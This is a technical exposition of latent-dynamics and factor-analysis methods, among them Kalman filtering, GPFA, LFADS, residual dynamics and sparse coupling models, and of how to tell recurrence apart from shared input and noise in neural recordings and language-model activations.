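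Because private noise does not carry over between rows, an analyst can separate it from process noise. In the one-unit example, the variance is 2, the covariance with the previous value is 0.9, and the covariance with the value two steps back is 0.81. The ratio $0.81/0.9$ recovers the true $A = 0.9$. Dividing the one-step covariance by $A$ gives a latent variance of 1, which leaves 1 of the total variance of 2 for private noise.

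Given the parameters, the Kalman filter estimates the latent state one row at a time. It first predicts the new state and the error covariance of that prediction:

$$\hat z_{t|t-1} = A\hat z_{t-1|t-1} + Bu_t, \qquad P_{t|t-1} = A P_{t-1|t-1}A^\top + Q.$$

It then corrects the prediction with the new activation:

$$\hat z_{t|t} = \hat z_{t|t-1} + K_t\left(x_t - W\hat z_{t|t-1}\right), \qquad K_t = P_{t|t-1}W^\top\left(WP_{t|t-1}W^\top + R\right)^{-1}.$$

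The Kalman gain matrix $K_t$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new data. The error covariance after the correction is $P_{t|t} = (I - K_tW)P_{t|t-1}$. In the one-unit example, $Q$ is 0.19 and the gain settles at about 0.30, so the filter moves about 30% of the way from its prediction to the observed value.

The filter uses only past and present rows. A smoother then runs backwards through the table to add information from later rows. In the example, the error variance is 0.50 for an estimate from a single row, 0.30 with the filter and 0.22 with the smoother.

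Expectation maximization estimates the parameters by alternating between states and regressions, as it does for factor analysis. The first step runs the smoother with the current parameters. With no input, the second step sets

$$A = \left(\sum_t \mathbb{E}[z_t z_{t-1}^\top]\right)\left(\sum_t \mathbb{E}[z_{t-1} z_{t-1}^\top]\right)^{-1},$$

and similar regressions give $W$, $Q$ and $R$. The expectations include the remaining uncertainty about the states, which corrects the shrinkage that affected plain regression. The procedure may stop at a local maximum of the likelihood. *Linear Dynamical Systems*, a set of course notes, points out that the filter also yields the probability of each activation given the earlier ones. An analyst can add these up over held-out texts to choose the number of latent dimensions.

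Because the latent coordinates are arbitrary, the size of $Q$ has no meaning by itself. Roweis and Ghahramani show that rescaling the state can turn any $Q$ into the identity matrix. Comparing process noise with private noise requires expressing the process noise in units of the activations, as $WQW^\top$.

### Smooth factors and switching regimes

Gaussian-process factor analysis (GPFA) drops the transition matrix. It keeps $x_t = Wz_t + r_t$ with private noise, but assumes only that each factor changes smoothly. A common choice for the covariance of factor $k$ at steps $t$ and $s$ is

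$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_{t,k}, z_{s,k}) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-s)^2}{2\tau_k^2}\right),$$

so values of the factor $\tau_k$ steps apart have a correlation of 0.61. Expectation maximization estimates whole trajectories, then updates $W$, $R$ and the timescales $\tau_k$. The output is a smooth path for each factor, its timescale, and each unit's private variance.

A smoothness assumption can describe the same statistics as a transition rule. For example, a GPFA factor whose covariance between times $t$ and $s$ is $0.9^{|t-s|}$ has exactly the same distribution as a latent state that follows $A = 0.9$. GPFA's independent factors also have the same statistics forwards and backwards in time, so it cannot represent a consistent direction of rotation. *Building population models for large-scale neural recordings* (2021) describes an extension, GPFADS, that makes the learned trajectories less probable in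 reverse. In language models, a new word can also change an activation abruptly, and GPFA would smooth over the change.

A switching linear dynamical system allows abrupt changes. At each step a hidden label $s_t$ selects one of several linear rules:

$$z_t = A_{s_t} z_{t-1} + b_{s_t} + q_t.$$

In the basic version, the probability of each label depends only on the previous label. In the recurrent version it also depends on the previous latent state, so a regime can begin when the state enters a certain region. The output is a probability for each regime at every step and a separate map for each regime.

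Exact estimation has to consider every possible sequence of regime labels, and three regimes over 100 tokens allow about $5 \times 10^{47}$ sequences. Murphy (1998), in *Switching Kalman Filters*, gives a general approximate inference algorithm and estimates the parameters with expectation maximization. The recurrent version approximates a nonlinear system with linear pieces (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*), so several regimes may together approximate a single nonlinear map rather than correspond to distinct states of the network.

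### Recurrent networks fitted to the data

A nonlinear rule can replace the linear pieces. In a low-rank recurrent network, the matrix of connections between units is a product $WN^\top$ of two thin matrices, so activity passes through only a few dimensions. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, write the network as a latent model, which in discrete steps is

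$$z_t = a z_{t-1} + N^\top \phi(W z_{t-1}) + q_t, \qquad x_t = W z_t + r_t.$$

The number $a$ sets how much of the state persists without the connections, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each unit.

One method fits a network using many candidate latent trajectories, called particles. At each step it extends every particle, weights it by how well it fits the new observation, and resamples the particles by weight. The weights also give an estimate of the likelihood, which the method then increases by gradient ascent. In a test on data from a known rank-2 network, the fitted network recovered both the oscillation and the amount of process noise. The noise estimate was wrong when there were too few particles or when the method extended them without using the new observation.

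The low rank makes the network easier to analyse. If $\phi$ is piecewise linear, the network is linear within each region of its state space. An analyst can then find its fixed points, the states that map to themselves, by solving one linear system per region. With 100 units and one bend per unit, there could be $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) regions, but at rank 2 activity can reach at most 5,051 of them.

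A network that fits well may still have the wrong latent dynamics. In *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics and Connectivity*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 units that depended on two independent three-dimensional systems. All the methods they compared reconstructed the units about equally well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.85. They also measured dependence between the two latent groups, for which the true value was about 0.1. Their method, which penalizes this dependence, gave 0.13, while an ordinary low-rank network gave 0.86.

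Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems (LFADS) uses a larger recurrent network and infers the inputs as well. Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, designed it for counts of neural spikes. Its generator is

$$g_t = \mathrm{RNN}(g_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad z_t = F g_t, \qquad \text{rate}_t = \exp(W z_t + b).$$

The state $g_t$ evolves from an initial condition $g_0$. A linear map $F$ reduces the state to a few factors, which set each neuron's firing rate. Each neuron's observed spike count is then drawn independently from a Poisson distribution with that rate.

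An encoder network reads the whole recording forwards and backwards to infer $g_0$. A controller network compares the encoder's output with the generator's factors and infers the input $u_t$ at each step. Training maximizes

$$\text{log-likelihood of the data} - \text{penalty on } g_0 \text{ and } u_t,$$

where the penalty grows as the inferred distributions move away from simple prior distributions. The input also has few dimensions. These restrictions push the generator to explain what it can by itself and leave $u_t$ for changes it could not have produced.

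To apply LFADS to a language model, an analyst would have to replace the Poisson distribution, because activations can be negative, and could supply the tokens as inputs instead of having the model infer the inputs. Sussillo and colleagues describe feeding observed variables to the generator but did not implement it. A wrong noise distribution can distort the latent trajectories and make process noise hard to distinguish from observation noise, according to Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems*.

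### All three parts in one model

A simpler model also holds recurrence, shared variation and private noise at once:

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + W f_t + r_t.$$

The first term depends on the whole previous activation. The factors $f_t$ are shared shocks that move many units at the same step and that earlier activations do not predict. The last term is specific to each unit. A known input can be included as another term, $Bu_t$. Economists use similar models for large sets of related series, and *Structural Analysis of Vector Autoregressive Models* (2023) describes a version with several lags.

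Private noise here carries over to later steps, unlike in a linear dynamical system. The noise is private only in how it enters, because $A$ acts on the whole activation and a shock to one unit can affect that unit and others at the next step. The network of Li and colleagues is a low-rank version of the combined model. It applies a nonlinear function to $x_{t-1}$ and has process noise in place of the shared shocks.

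If the shocks are unpredictable, we can fit the combined model in two stages. We first regress $x_t$ on $x_{t-1}$ to estimate $A$. The residuals $e_t = x_t - Ax_{t-1}$ have covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(e_t) = WW^\top + R$, so we can then use factor analysis to separate the shared loadings $W$ from the private variances $R$. If the residuals of three units had the covariance matrix from the earlier factor-analysis example, the second stage would return loadings of 2, 1 and 1 and private variances of 1, 1 and 16.

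Leaving out $Wf_t$ does not bias an unrestricted $A$ when the shocks are unpredictable, but it makes the estimated uncertainty far too small. Suppose 1,000 units each have a shared shock of variance 1, with equal loadings, and private noise of variance 1. The average of their prediction errors has a variance of about 1, because averaging does not cancel the shared shock. Treating all the error as private would give a variance of only 0.002.

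If $f_t$ persists, $A$ is biased too. Take two units that do not influence each other or themselves, so the true $A$ is zero. Each equals a common factor of variance 1 plus private noise of variance 1, and the factor keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next. Regression gives

$$\hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

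Each unit appears to influence itself and the other. Recording more units of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because although the individual matrix entries shrink, the largest eigenvalue rises from 0.6 towards 0.9, so the apparent dynamics become stronger.

Running factor analysis on the residuals afterwards would not correct the estimate of $A$. The alternative is to estimate the factors and $A$ jointly, by alternating between extracting common factors from $x_t - Ax_{t-1}$ and regressing $x_t - Wf_t$ on $x_{t-1}$. *Density-valued VAR Models with Latent Factors* (2026) likewise aims to estimate the lagged effects that remain after adjusting for common factors. Errors in the estimated factors can still cause errors in $A$, and *Regularized Estimation of High-dimensional Factor-Augmented Vector Autoregressive (FAVAR) Models* (2019) shows, for a related model, that errors in the factors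 weaken the guarantees on the accuracy of the estimated lagged effects. The adjustment also cannot determine whether a persistent factor came from the text or from the network's computation.

Making $A$ too flexible causes a different failure, overfitting. With 4,096 units and 2,000 tokens, an unrestricted $A$ fits every activation exactly. The residuals are then zero, and so are the estimated shared shocks and private variances, whatever their true values. Checking predictions on held-out texts would reveal the overfitting, and limiting the rank of $A$ reduces it. If the rank is too low, real dynamics end up in the residuals and can be mistaken for shocks.

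Nonlinear models can also be flexible enough to learn dynamics that the true system lacks. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022) compared models against simulated systems whose dynamics were known. Models that used a neural network to specify the state's rate of change learned dynamics with the true number of dimensions and little that was superfluous. The more common recurrent networks did less well on both measures.

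The table lists the terms in each method's usual form. "Optional" means an analyst can add a known input, such as the token's embedding.

| Method | Transition rule | Input term | Shared shocks | Private noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Linear, between activations | Optional | Not separated | Not separated |
| DMD | Linear, between reduced activations | No | No | No |
| Linear dynamical system | Linear, between latent states | Optional | Yes, as process noise | Yes, if $R$ is diagonal |
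| GPFA | None | No | No, smooth factors instead | Yes |
| Switching linear dynamical system | One linear rule per regime | Optional | Yes, as process noise | Yes, if $R$ is diagonal |
| Low-rank recurrent network | Nonlinear, in a few dimensions | Optional | Yes, as process noise | Yes, if $R$ is diagonal |
| LFADS | Nonlinear | Inferred | Only through inferred inputs | Yes, Poisson |
| Combined model | Linear, between activations | Optional | Yes | Yes, carried forward by $A$ |

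## Can recurrence be told apart from shared input?

A unit's value can persist because the network feeds it back or because the unit's input changes slowly. Take a recurrent unit, which multiplies its last value by 0.9 and adds fresh noise, and a copying unit, which has no memory and repeats whatever input it receives:

$$\text{recurrent unit:}\quad x_t = 0.9\,x_{t-1} + q_t, \qquad\qquad \text{copying unit:}\quad x_t = u_t, \quad u_t = 0.9\,u_{t-1} + q_t.$$

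If the noise $q_t$ has the same distribution in both systems, the sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ does too. Regression on the previous value gives a coefficient of 0.9 for both units, and no other method can separate them using recordings of $x$ alone, however long the recordings are. An intervention can separate them, because raising the recurrent unit by 1 raises its next value by 0.9, while raising the copying unit by 1 leaves its next value unchanged.

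Text is a persistent input of this kind, since topic, language and style usually carry over from one token to the next. An analyst of a language model knows the text and can include it in the regression. If $u_t$ itself is a predictor, the regression correctly gives the copying unit a coefficient of 0 on its previous value and 1 on the input. In practice the analyst has only the tokens, which affect the unit through all the layers below it, and must estimate $u_t$ from them. If the estimate equals $u_t$ plus an independent error with the same variance as $u_t$, the coefficients become about 0.76 on the previous value and 0.16 on the estimate, so most of the false recurrence remains.

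A unit can also have both a memory and a persistent input:

$$x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad u_t = \rho\,u_{t-1} + q_t.$$

Substituting for the input gives $x_t = (a+\rho)\,x_{t-1} - a\rho\,x_{t-2} + q_t$, which stays the same when $a$ and $\rho$ are swapped. For example, if a unit keeps 50% of its value at each step and its input keeps 90%, swapping the two percentages leaves the unit's statistics unchanged. The recordings therefore determine the two decay rates but not which one belongs to the network.

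The same ambiguity appears in realistic models. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a network model of motor cortex to population activity, optimizing the external inputs for each choice of recurrent connection strengths. The error was essentially the same across a wide range of strengths, from no recurrent connections to strong ones.

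Assumptions about the input can make recurrence distinguishable from shared input. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity across brain areas*, the network model that matched the recordings had a recurrence strength of about 0.82. Cutting this to 0.1 and roughly tripling the external input left two summary statistics of the variances and covariances unchanged, but a third no longer matched. The paper takes this mismatch as evidence for strong recurrence. However, the added input was uncorrelated, whereas text drives many units of a language model together, so the same statistic would be poor evidence of recurrence there.

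### When a latent model and a recurrent network coincide

In a linear dynamical system, the units do not affect one another. They all read out a latent state that has its own dynamics. In a low-rank linear recurrent network, the units do drive one another, through a few dimensions:

$$x_t = J x_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad J = W N^\top.$$

If the two models made different predictions, an analyst could fit both and see which did better. In *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network models*, Valente, Ostojic and Pillow (2021) worked out when the two models' predictions differ.

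The difference lies in how much of the past is useful. In the recurrent network, the latest row contains everything that helps predict the next. In a linear dynamical system, observation noise partly hides the latent state, so earlier rows help too, and the Kalman filter uses them. The recurrent network that best imitates a linear dynamical system in its steady state has

$$J = W A P W^\top \left(W P W^\top + R\right)^{-1}.$$

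Regression would find this matrix. It reproduces the covariance within a row and between successive rows, but generally not between rows further apart. In the earlier one-unit example, where $A = 0.9$ but regression gives $J = 0.45$, the covariance between values two steps apart is 0.81 in the linear dynamical system but only about 0.41 in the recurrent network.

The gap closes as the number of units grows. If $n$ units all read the same latent state with loading 1, each with private noise of variance 1, $J$ multiplies their shared mode by $0.9\,n/(n+1)$. This factor is 0.45 for one unit, 0.82 for ten, 0.891 for 100 and 0.8998 for 4,096. Averaging over many units cancels the private noise, so earlier rows add almost nothing to the estimate of the latent state from a single row.

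Valente and colleagues proved this for random, independent loadings when the number of units is large compared with the number of latent dimensions. In their simulation of a one-dimensional latent state, the recurrent approximation missed the longer-range covariances when there were three units, but the difference had vanished by 100 units. The two models also coincide exactly if there is no observation noise, or if the noise is orthogonal to the shared modes. Orthogonality is very restrictive when the noise is private to each unit, because every unit that takes part in a shared mode would need to have no noise.

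When a mode spreads over most of a language model's thousands of units, the recurrent network and the linear dynamical system nearly coincide. The fit would then be almost the same whether those units drove one another or only responded to a common variable in the text. A mode confined to a few units with large private variance would be an exception. The two models still respond differently to an intervention. Changing the activation changes the next row in the recurrent network, but in the linear dynamical system the next row changes only if the latent state is changed too.

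The conversion also works in the other direction. Any linear recurrent network of rank $r$ has an equivalent linear dynamical system with between $r$ and $2r$ latent dimensions, although its process noise and observation noise may be correlated. The extra dimensions arise because the network can read from one set of directions and write to another. Suppose unit 1 is pure noise and unit 2 receives 0.9 times the previous value of unit 1. The connection matrix has rank one, but the latent state needs two dimensions, one for the direction the connection reads from and one for the direction it writes to. External inputs add their own directions, and token embeddings could add many. The number of latent dimensions in a fit therefore can't be taken as the number of recurrent channels.

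### False connections when every unit is visible

Recording the whole network, as is possible with a language model, does not necessarily remove these problems. Das and Fiete (2019), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, found that sophisticated algorithms make systematic errors even with large amounts of data from every unit. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) describes the typical error as inferring connections where none exist. This happens when units are strongly correlated and the statistical model does not match the true dynamics. More data does not eliminate the error, because an exact match is unrealistic.

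Sampling units less often than they update can create a false connection, even when every unit is recorded. Suppose unit 1 drives unit 2 and unit 2 drives unit 3, each with a weight of 0.9 and a delay of one step. An analyst who records all three units at every second step will find a direct connection of 0.81 from unit 1 to unit 3 and miss the two real ones. Analyses that use one row per sentence could make this error, because the model computes token by token.

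Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) proposes suppressing the network with a simple input and measuring its activity while it is still far from equilibrium. The opening example suggests why this helps. If an experimenter sets both units to −10 and then releases them, the recurrent unit returns slowly, through about −9 and −8.1, while the copying unit immediately returns to the value of its input. The equivalent in a language model is to overwrite part of an activation with an unusual value and track the recovery over later steps. The experimenter can choose the exact value for each unit, so the suppression can be precise. But a value far outside the normal range may cause behaviour that the network never shows on ordinary text.

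### Subtracting the average response

*Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (Galgali, Sahani and Mante, 2023) presents a method that does not require an intervention. An animal repeats a task many times under the same conditions, and its neural activity varies a little between repetitions. The residual is the activity on one repetition minus the average over all repetitions.

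For a linear system, subtracting the average removes the input. If every repetition $k$ has the same input $u_t$, then

$$z_t^{(k)} = A z_{t-1}^{(k)} + B u_t + q_t^{(k)}, \qquad \bar z_t = A \bar z_{t-1} + B u_t + \bar q_t,$$

and the difference between the two equations is

$$z_t^{(k)} - \bar z_t = A\left(z_{t-1}^{(k)} - \bar z_{t-1}\right) + \left(q_t^{(k)} - \bar q_t\right).$$

The residuals no longer contain the term $Bu_t$, and $A$ describes how a chance deviation grows or decays. In the recurrent unit from the opening example, deviations shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. The copying unit has no deviations when its input repeats exactly, and any private noise it had would not persist. In a nonlinear network, the residuals follow the local slope of the map at the average trajectory, so the input can still affect the result by moving that trajectory to a different region.

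Galgali, Sahani and Mante applied the method to the prefrontal cortex of macaques that were making decisions and reporting them with eye movements. The average activity rotated strongly during the eye movements, and a fit to the averages could have attributed this to rotational dynamics. The recurrent dynamics they estimated from the residuals changed over time but were stable throughout. This suggested that inputs from other areas drove the rotation.

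Regression on the residuals relies heavily on the input being the same in each repetition. If part of the copying unit's input differs between repetitions and keeps 90% of its value from step to step, the regression gives 0.9 again. An animal's arousal could be an input of this kind.

Running a language model twice on the same prompt gives the same activations apart from rounding, so there are no residuals to study. Using different prompts on the same topic, or sampling different continuations of one prompt, would create differences, but these would come from the text and persist with it. An experimenter can get residuals without changing the text by adding small random vectors to the activations and rerunning the later computation. Regression on the resulting differences would estimate how the network carries disturbances forward. In an ordinary transformer with the text fixed, the effect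 of one position on the next at the same layer must be zero, because no connection leads from one to the other. In a looped transformer, disturbances can pass from one iteration to the next, so the method could measure something new. Mante describes predicting the effects of small perturbations as a use of residual dynamics, and a language model would allow a direct check of those predictions.

### Estimating background and coupling together

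When the input does vary between repetitions, another option is to model that variation explicitly. Xin and Kass (2025), in *Identifying interactions across brain areas while accounting for individual-neuron dynamics*, split the logarithm of each neuron's firing rate into three terms:

$$\log \text{rate} = \text{background} + \text{coupling} + \text{own recent spikes}.$$

The background consists of a few smooth curves whose shape can change on every trial, with a separate weight for each neuron. The coupling depends on the recent spikes of other neurons. If the background were flexible enough, it could also fit the effects of the coupling, so Xin and Kass assume that the background changes more slowly than those effects and penalize rough curves.

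Xin and Kass tested the method on two simulated populations of 50 neurons, with 2,000 trials of half a second each. Ten neurons in one population influenced ten in the other, and the background varied on a timescale of 300 milliseconds. The fit recovered both the coupling and the background. A harder test used more realistic neurons, in two populations that had no connections between them but received correlated inputs. Reduced-rank regression and the other existing methods in the comparison attributed some of this shared variation to coupling, and the error grew as the inputs became more correlated. The joint model kept its estimate of coupling low throughout, but lost this advantage when they removed the trial-to-trial background.

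The success depended on the smoothness assumption. In one fit, Xin and Kass removed the penalty, increased the background's basis curves from 10 to 50, and added latent dimensions and factors. The predicted firing rates were still close to the truth, but the model attributed the coupling's effects to the background. Prediction error is also weak evidence for separating coupling from background in real data. On recordings from mouse visual cortex, the full model had a test loss of 0.0567, and removing either the coupling or the trial-to-trial background raised it to 0.0574.

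The assumption that inputs are slower than coupling is doubtful for language models. Topic and language change slowly, but the current word changes at every token. A recurrent state that stores something for hundreds of tokens would also be slow, so the model would assign it to the background. The two units in the opening example have exactly the same timescale, so no smoothness penalty could tell them apart.

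In *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning and functional coupling*, Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026) instead assume sparsity, meaning that most possible influences are exactly zero. Their model includes coupling between recorded neurons, responses to a known stimulus, and latent variables for everything unrecorded. They found that unobserved shared variation usually inflates the estimated coupling and shrinks the estimated response to the stimulus.

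The same error occurs in a small example with two unconnected neurons. Each responds to a stimulus with a weight of 1 and has private noise of variance 1, and both receive a shared, unobserved influence of variance 1. Regressing one neuron on the other and on the stimulus gives 0.5 for the coupling, which should be 0, and 0.5 for the stimulus, which should be 1. Adding a latent variable to the model does not determine the coupling, because a version with a coupling of 0.5 and no shared influence also fits the data perfectly.

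Sachdeva and colleagues removed the errors by first correctly selecting which influences were zero and then estimating the rest. Neither latent variables nor sparse estimation alone was enough. In recordings from visual and auditory cortex, common methods typically overestimated the interactions between neurons and underestimated the effect of the stimulus.

An analyst can tell from a language model's architecture that some couplings are zero, such as those between successive positions at the same layer. The architecture of a looped transformer might rule out very few couplings, in which case the analyst would need another reason to believe that most of them are zero.

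### Recovery tests with known answers

Simulated systems allow a direct check because the experimenter knows the true dynamics. *Recurrent circuit dynamics underlie persistent activity in the macaque frontoparietal network* fitted a coupling model to 20 neurons from a simulated memory network, with 500 trials per session, while varying the strength of the network's recurrent connections. The paper concludes that recurrent strength could explain why coupling differed between two areas of macaque cortex. But the simulations varied only recurrent strength, so they do not show whether a stronger shared input could have produced the same difference.

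Fitted models can have the wrong dynamics even when there is no input. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* simulated a three-dimensional chaotic system, converted its state to the firing rates of ten neurons, and drew random spikes from those rates. It then fitted gated recurrent networks and neural differential equations, which model the state's rate of change. It measured how well each model reproduced the firing rates, and what fraction of the variance in the model's latent state the true state could explain.

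The neural differential equation needed three dimensions to reconstruct the firing rates, and a gated network needed ten to do as well. The true state explained 94% of the latent variance in the neural differential equation, but only 69% in the best gated network, which had 50 dimensions. Larger gated networks also had many extra directions in which the state decayed towards a fixed point. An analyst reading off the eigenvalues would have mistaken these directions for properties of the data.

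The models that best reconstructed the spikes did not always have the right number of dimensions. On the Lorenz attractor, another three-dimensional system, neural differential equations with five or ten dimensions fitted the spikes better than those with three. None of the models found a fixed point that lay far from the recorded trajectories, so the recordings limit what any of these methods can recover.

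Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, looked for a prediction score that would penalize unnecessary dynamics. They generated data from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between discrete states. Theirs had four states and visited them in a nearly fixed cycle. They trained 400 hidden Markov models with 4 to 15 states on the data. The usual score, co-smoothing, measures how well a model can infer its latent states from some neurons and use those states to predict the other neurons.

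All 400 models scored well, and their latent states contained the true ones. Many of the models also had dynamics that the original system lacked. One eight-state model had the correct cycle but also extra states leading into and out of it. The extra states produced the same output as true ones, so they did not make the predictions worse.

The proposed check is to keep the latent states fixed and learn to predict new neurons from only a few trials, six in this experiment. A model that uses two states where one is enough has to estimate the output of each from half as much data. In the simplest case that Dabholkar and Barak analysed, the expected loss in log-likelihood from $k$ trials is about $1/(2k)$ for the model without superfluous dynamics and $1/k$ for the model with them. With six trials the losses are about 0.08 and 0.17, but with 600 they are about 0.0008 and 0.0017, so the difference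 is hard to detect with a large training set. Among the models with nearly optimal co-smoothing, those with higher few-shot scores had fewer superfluous dynamics.

The check would be easy to apply to language models. An analyst could fit latent states to most of the units, then learn to predict the remaining units from a few texts. The check would help remove unnecessary latent dimensions, but it would not show where the necessary ones come from. Describing either the recurrent unit or the copying unit takes exactly one latent dimension, so the two would get the same score.

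*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (Zang, Hao and Cai, 2026) distinguishes recovering a state from recovering its dynamics. It uses the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes a single nerve cell's electrical behaviour using its voltage and three hidden gating variables, $n$, $m$ and $h$, that control the flow of ions through the membrane. Zang, Hao and Cai simulated 2,600 trajectories of this model and trained latent models on the current and voltage alone. The latent models had to predict the next 20 milliseconds from 15 milliseconds of history.

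After training, Zang and colleagues fitted a map from each model's latent state and the voltage to the true gating variables. They used the same map to convert the model's dynamics into rates of change for the gates, and compared these with the rates given by the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. The table gives the results for $m$, a fast-changing gate, when the experimenter sets the voltage. Each entry is an $R^2$, averaged over five training runs.

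| Latent dimensions | Value of $m$ from voltage alone | Value of $m$ from voltage and latent state | Rate of change of $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The models recovered the gate's value almost perfectly but got its dynamics mostly wrong. The test was not at fault, because two sets of coordinates known to be correct scored 0.995 and 0.970 for the rate of change. Other kinds of model had the same problem. S4D, a sequence model and the best predictor in the study, scored 0.993 for the value of $m$ but only 0.406 for its rate of change.

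Part of the explanation is that fast variables magnify small errors. A gate relaxes towards its target at a rate equal to its distance from the target divided by a time constant. With a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in the gate's value causes an error of 0.1 per millisecond in its rate of change. The rest is a mismatch between the learned dynamics and the true equations, which can add to this error or partly cancel it.

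In the first column of results, the voltage, which is the input here, alone predicts $m$ with an $R^2$ of 0.976. A high decoding score therefore gives little information about the latent state unless the analyst compares it with what the input alone can predict. The same problem could arise in language models, where the text is the input.

Zang and colleagues also compared two versions of a method that discovers equations from data, one with access to the experimenter's input and one without. With three latent dimensions, both versions recovered the gates about equally well under new experimental conditions, scoring 0.735 and 0.740. For the rate of change when the experimenter set the voltage, the version with the input scored 0.63, while the version without it scored −0.12, which is worse than always predicting the average. Leaving out the input therefore had almost no effect on recovery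 of the state, and the error showed only in how the state responded to an intervention. A comparable test for a language model would use the fitted dynamics to predict how adding a vector to the activations changes a decoded state, then rerun the model with the vector added to check the prediction.

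## What is noise in a network that computes deterministically?

A neuron responds slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so neuroscientists can define noise by repetition. Suppose the response to stimulus $s$ on repetition $k$ is

$$x^{(k)}(s) = f(s) + \varepsilon^{(k)}(s).$$

The part $f(s)$ is the same on every repetition, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. If the noise is independent between repetitions, the covariance between two repetitions, taken across stimuli, equals the variance of $f$, and the rest of the variance is noise. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that two repetitions per stimulus are enough to compare two neural populations without bias, even when the noise is correlated across neurons.

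A language model given the same tokens twice returns nearly the same activations, so repeating an input would reveal almost no noise. Factor analysis and linear dynamical systems fitted to those activations still give private variances and process noise, so these quantities must come from something other than variation between runs.

### Where the leftover variation comes from

Most of it comes from words and context that the fitted model has no term for. Suppose a unit's value depends on the topic $z$ and the current word $w$, which are independent and equal 1 or −1 with equal probability:

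$$x = z + 2w + zw.$$

The unit's variance is 6. A fitted model that includes only the topic leaves 5 of this as noise. Adding the word reduces the noise to 1, and adding the combination of topic and word reduces it to zero. The unit computes the same function in all three cases, so a unit's private variance in a language model depends on which variables the analyst includes in the fitted model.

Residuals of this kind often violate the methods' assumptions about noise. Factor analysis assumes that noise is independent across units, but one omitted word can shift hundreds of units together. The residuals also may not be normally distributed. In the example, the model with only the topic leaves residuals of only −3, −1, 1 and 3. Residuals from fits to written reasoning can also have several separate peaks.

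The next token is sampled at random, but it affects later activations only through the text, so it belongs to the input $u_t$ in the three-part model. If the fitted model leaves out the input, the effect of each sampled token looks like process noise.

During training, dropout sets a random fraction of a layer's values to zero and scales up the others to compensate. At a rate of 10%, a value $x$ becomes $x/0.9$ nine times out of ten and zero otherwise, so its standard deviation is $|x|/3$. Dropout is close to true private noise in the layer where it acts, because each unit gets an independent draw. The next layer's weights then spread this noise across many units. Dropout is normally off when a trained model runs, so it doesn't affect recorded activations unless an experimenter turns it back on.

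Rounding does cause small differences between runs, because it can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, $(256+1)+1$ gives 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 each time, while $256+(1+1)$ gives 258. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order of summation according to the shape of the computation, so a prompt can get slightly different results alone and in a batch with other requests. One rounding in BF16 changes a number by at most about 0.4%, which has almost no effect on a covariance matrix.

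During generation, such a difference can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, after which the texts diverge. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared BF16 with another 16-bit format on the same hardware, always choosing the most probable token. Across six models and three benchmarks, 49–100% of prompts gave different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that over 90% of outputs diverged between hardware and software configurations in BF16, but only 2.2% did in a 32-bit format. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes custom software that removes this noise, giving outputs identical to the last bit. An analyst can also avoid the divergence in text by recording activations on one finished text.

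| Source | Does it differ when the same text is rerun? | Where a fitted model puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted words and context | No | Private noise, process noise or extra factors |
| Sampling the next token | No | The input, or process noise if the input is missing |
| Dropout | Yes, if switched on | Private noise, then shared variation in later layers |
| Rounding | Slightly | Mostly private noise, but very small |

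### How a wrong noise model distorts the dynamics

In the earlier one-unit example, the latent state has variance 1 and keeps 90% of its value at each step. If we halve the variance of the observation noise to 0.5, regressing each observation on the previous one still makes the state seem to decay too quickly, giving $0.9/1.5 = 0.6$. The ratio of the two-step to the one-step covariance, $0.81/0.9$, still gives the correct 0.9.

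More data does not remove the regression's bias. *Estimation in autoregressive model with measurement error* (2011) calls this regression the naive estimator and confirms that it remains biased in simulations with up to 10,000 observations. Adding earlier observations to the regression makes the state seem to depend directly on more than the previous step. In the example, where the state depends only on the previous step, regressing on the last two observations gives coefficients of 0.43 and 0.28. *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models* (2020) derives the effect of measurement error for any number of past steps.

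The ratio fails in the opposite direction when the noise persists. Suppose the state has variance 1 and no memory, while the noise has variance 0.5 and keeps 90% of its value at each step. The covariances one and two steps apart are 0.45 and 0.405. The correct answer for the state is 0, but regression gives 0.3 and the ratio gives 0.9. The ratio attributes all the persistence of the noise to the state.

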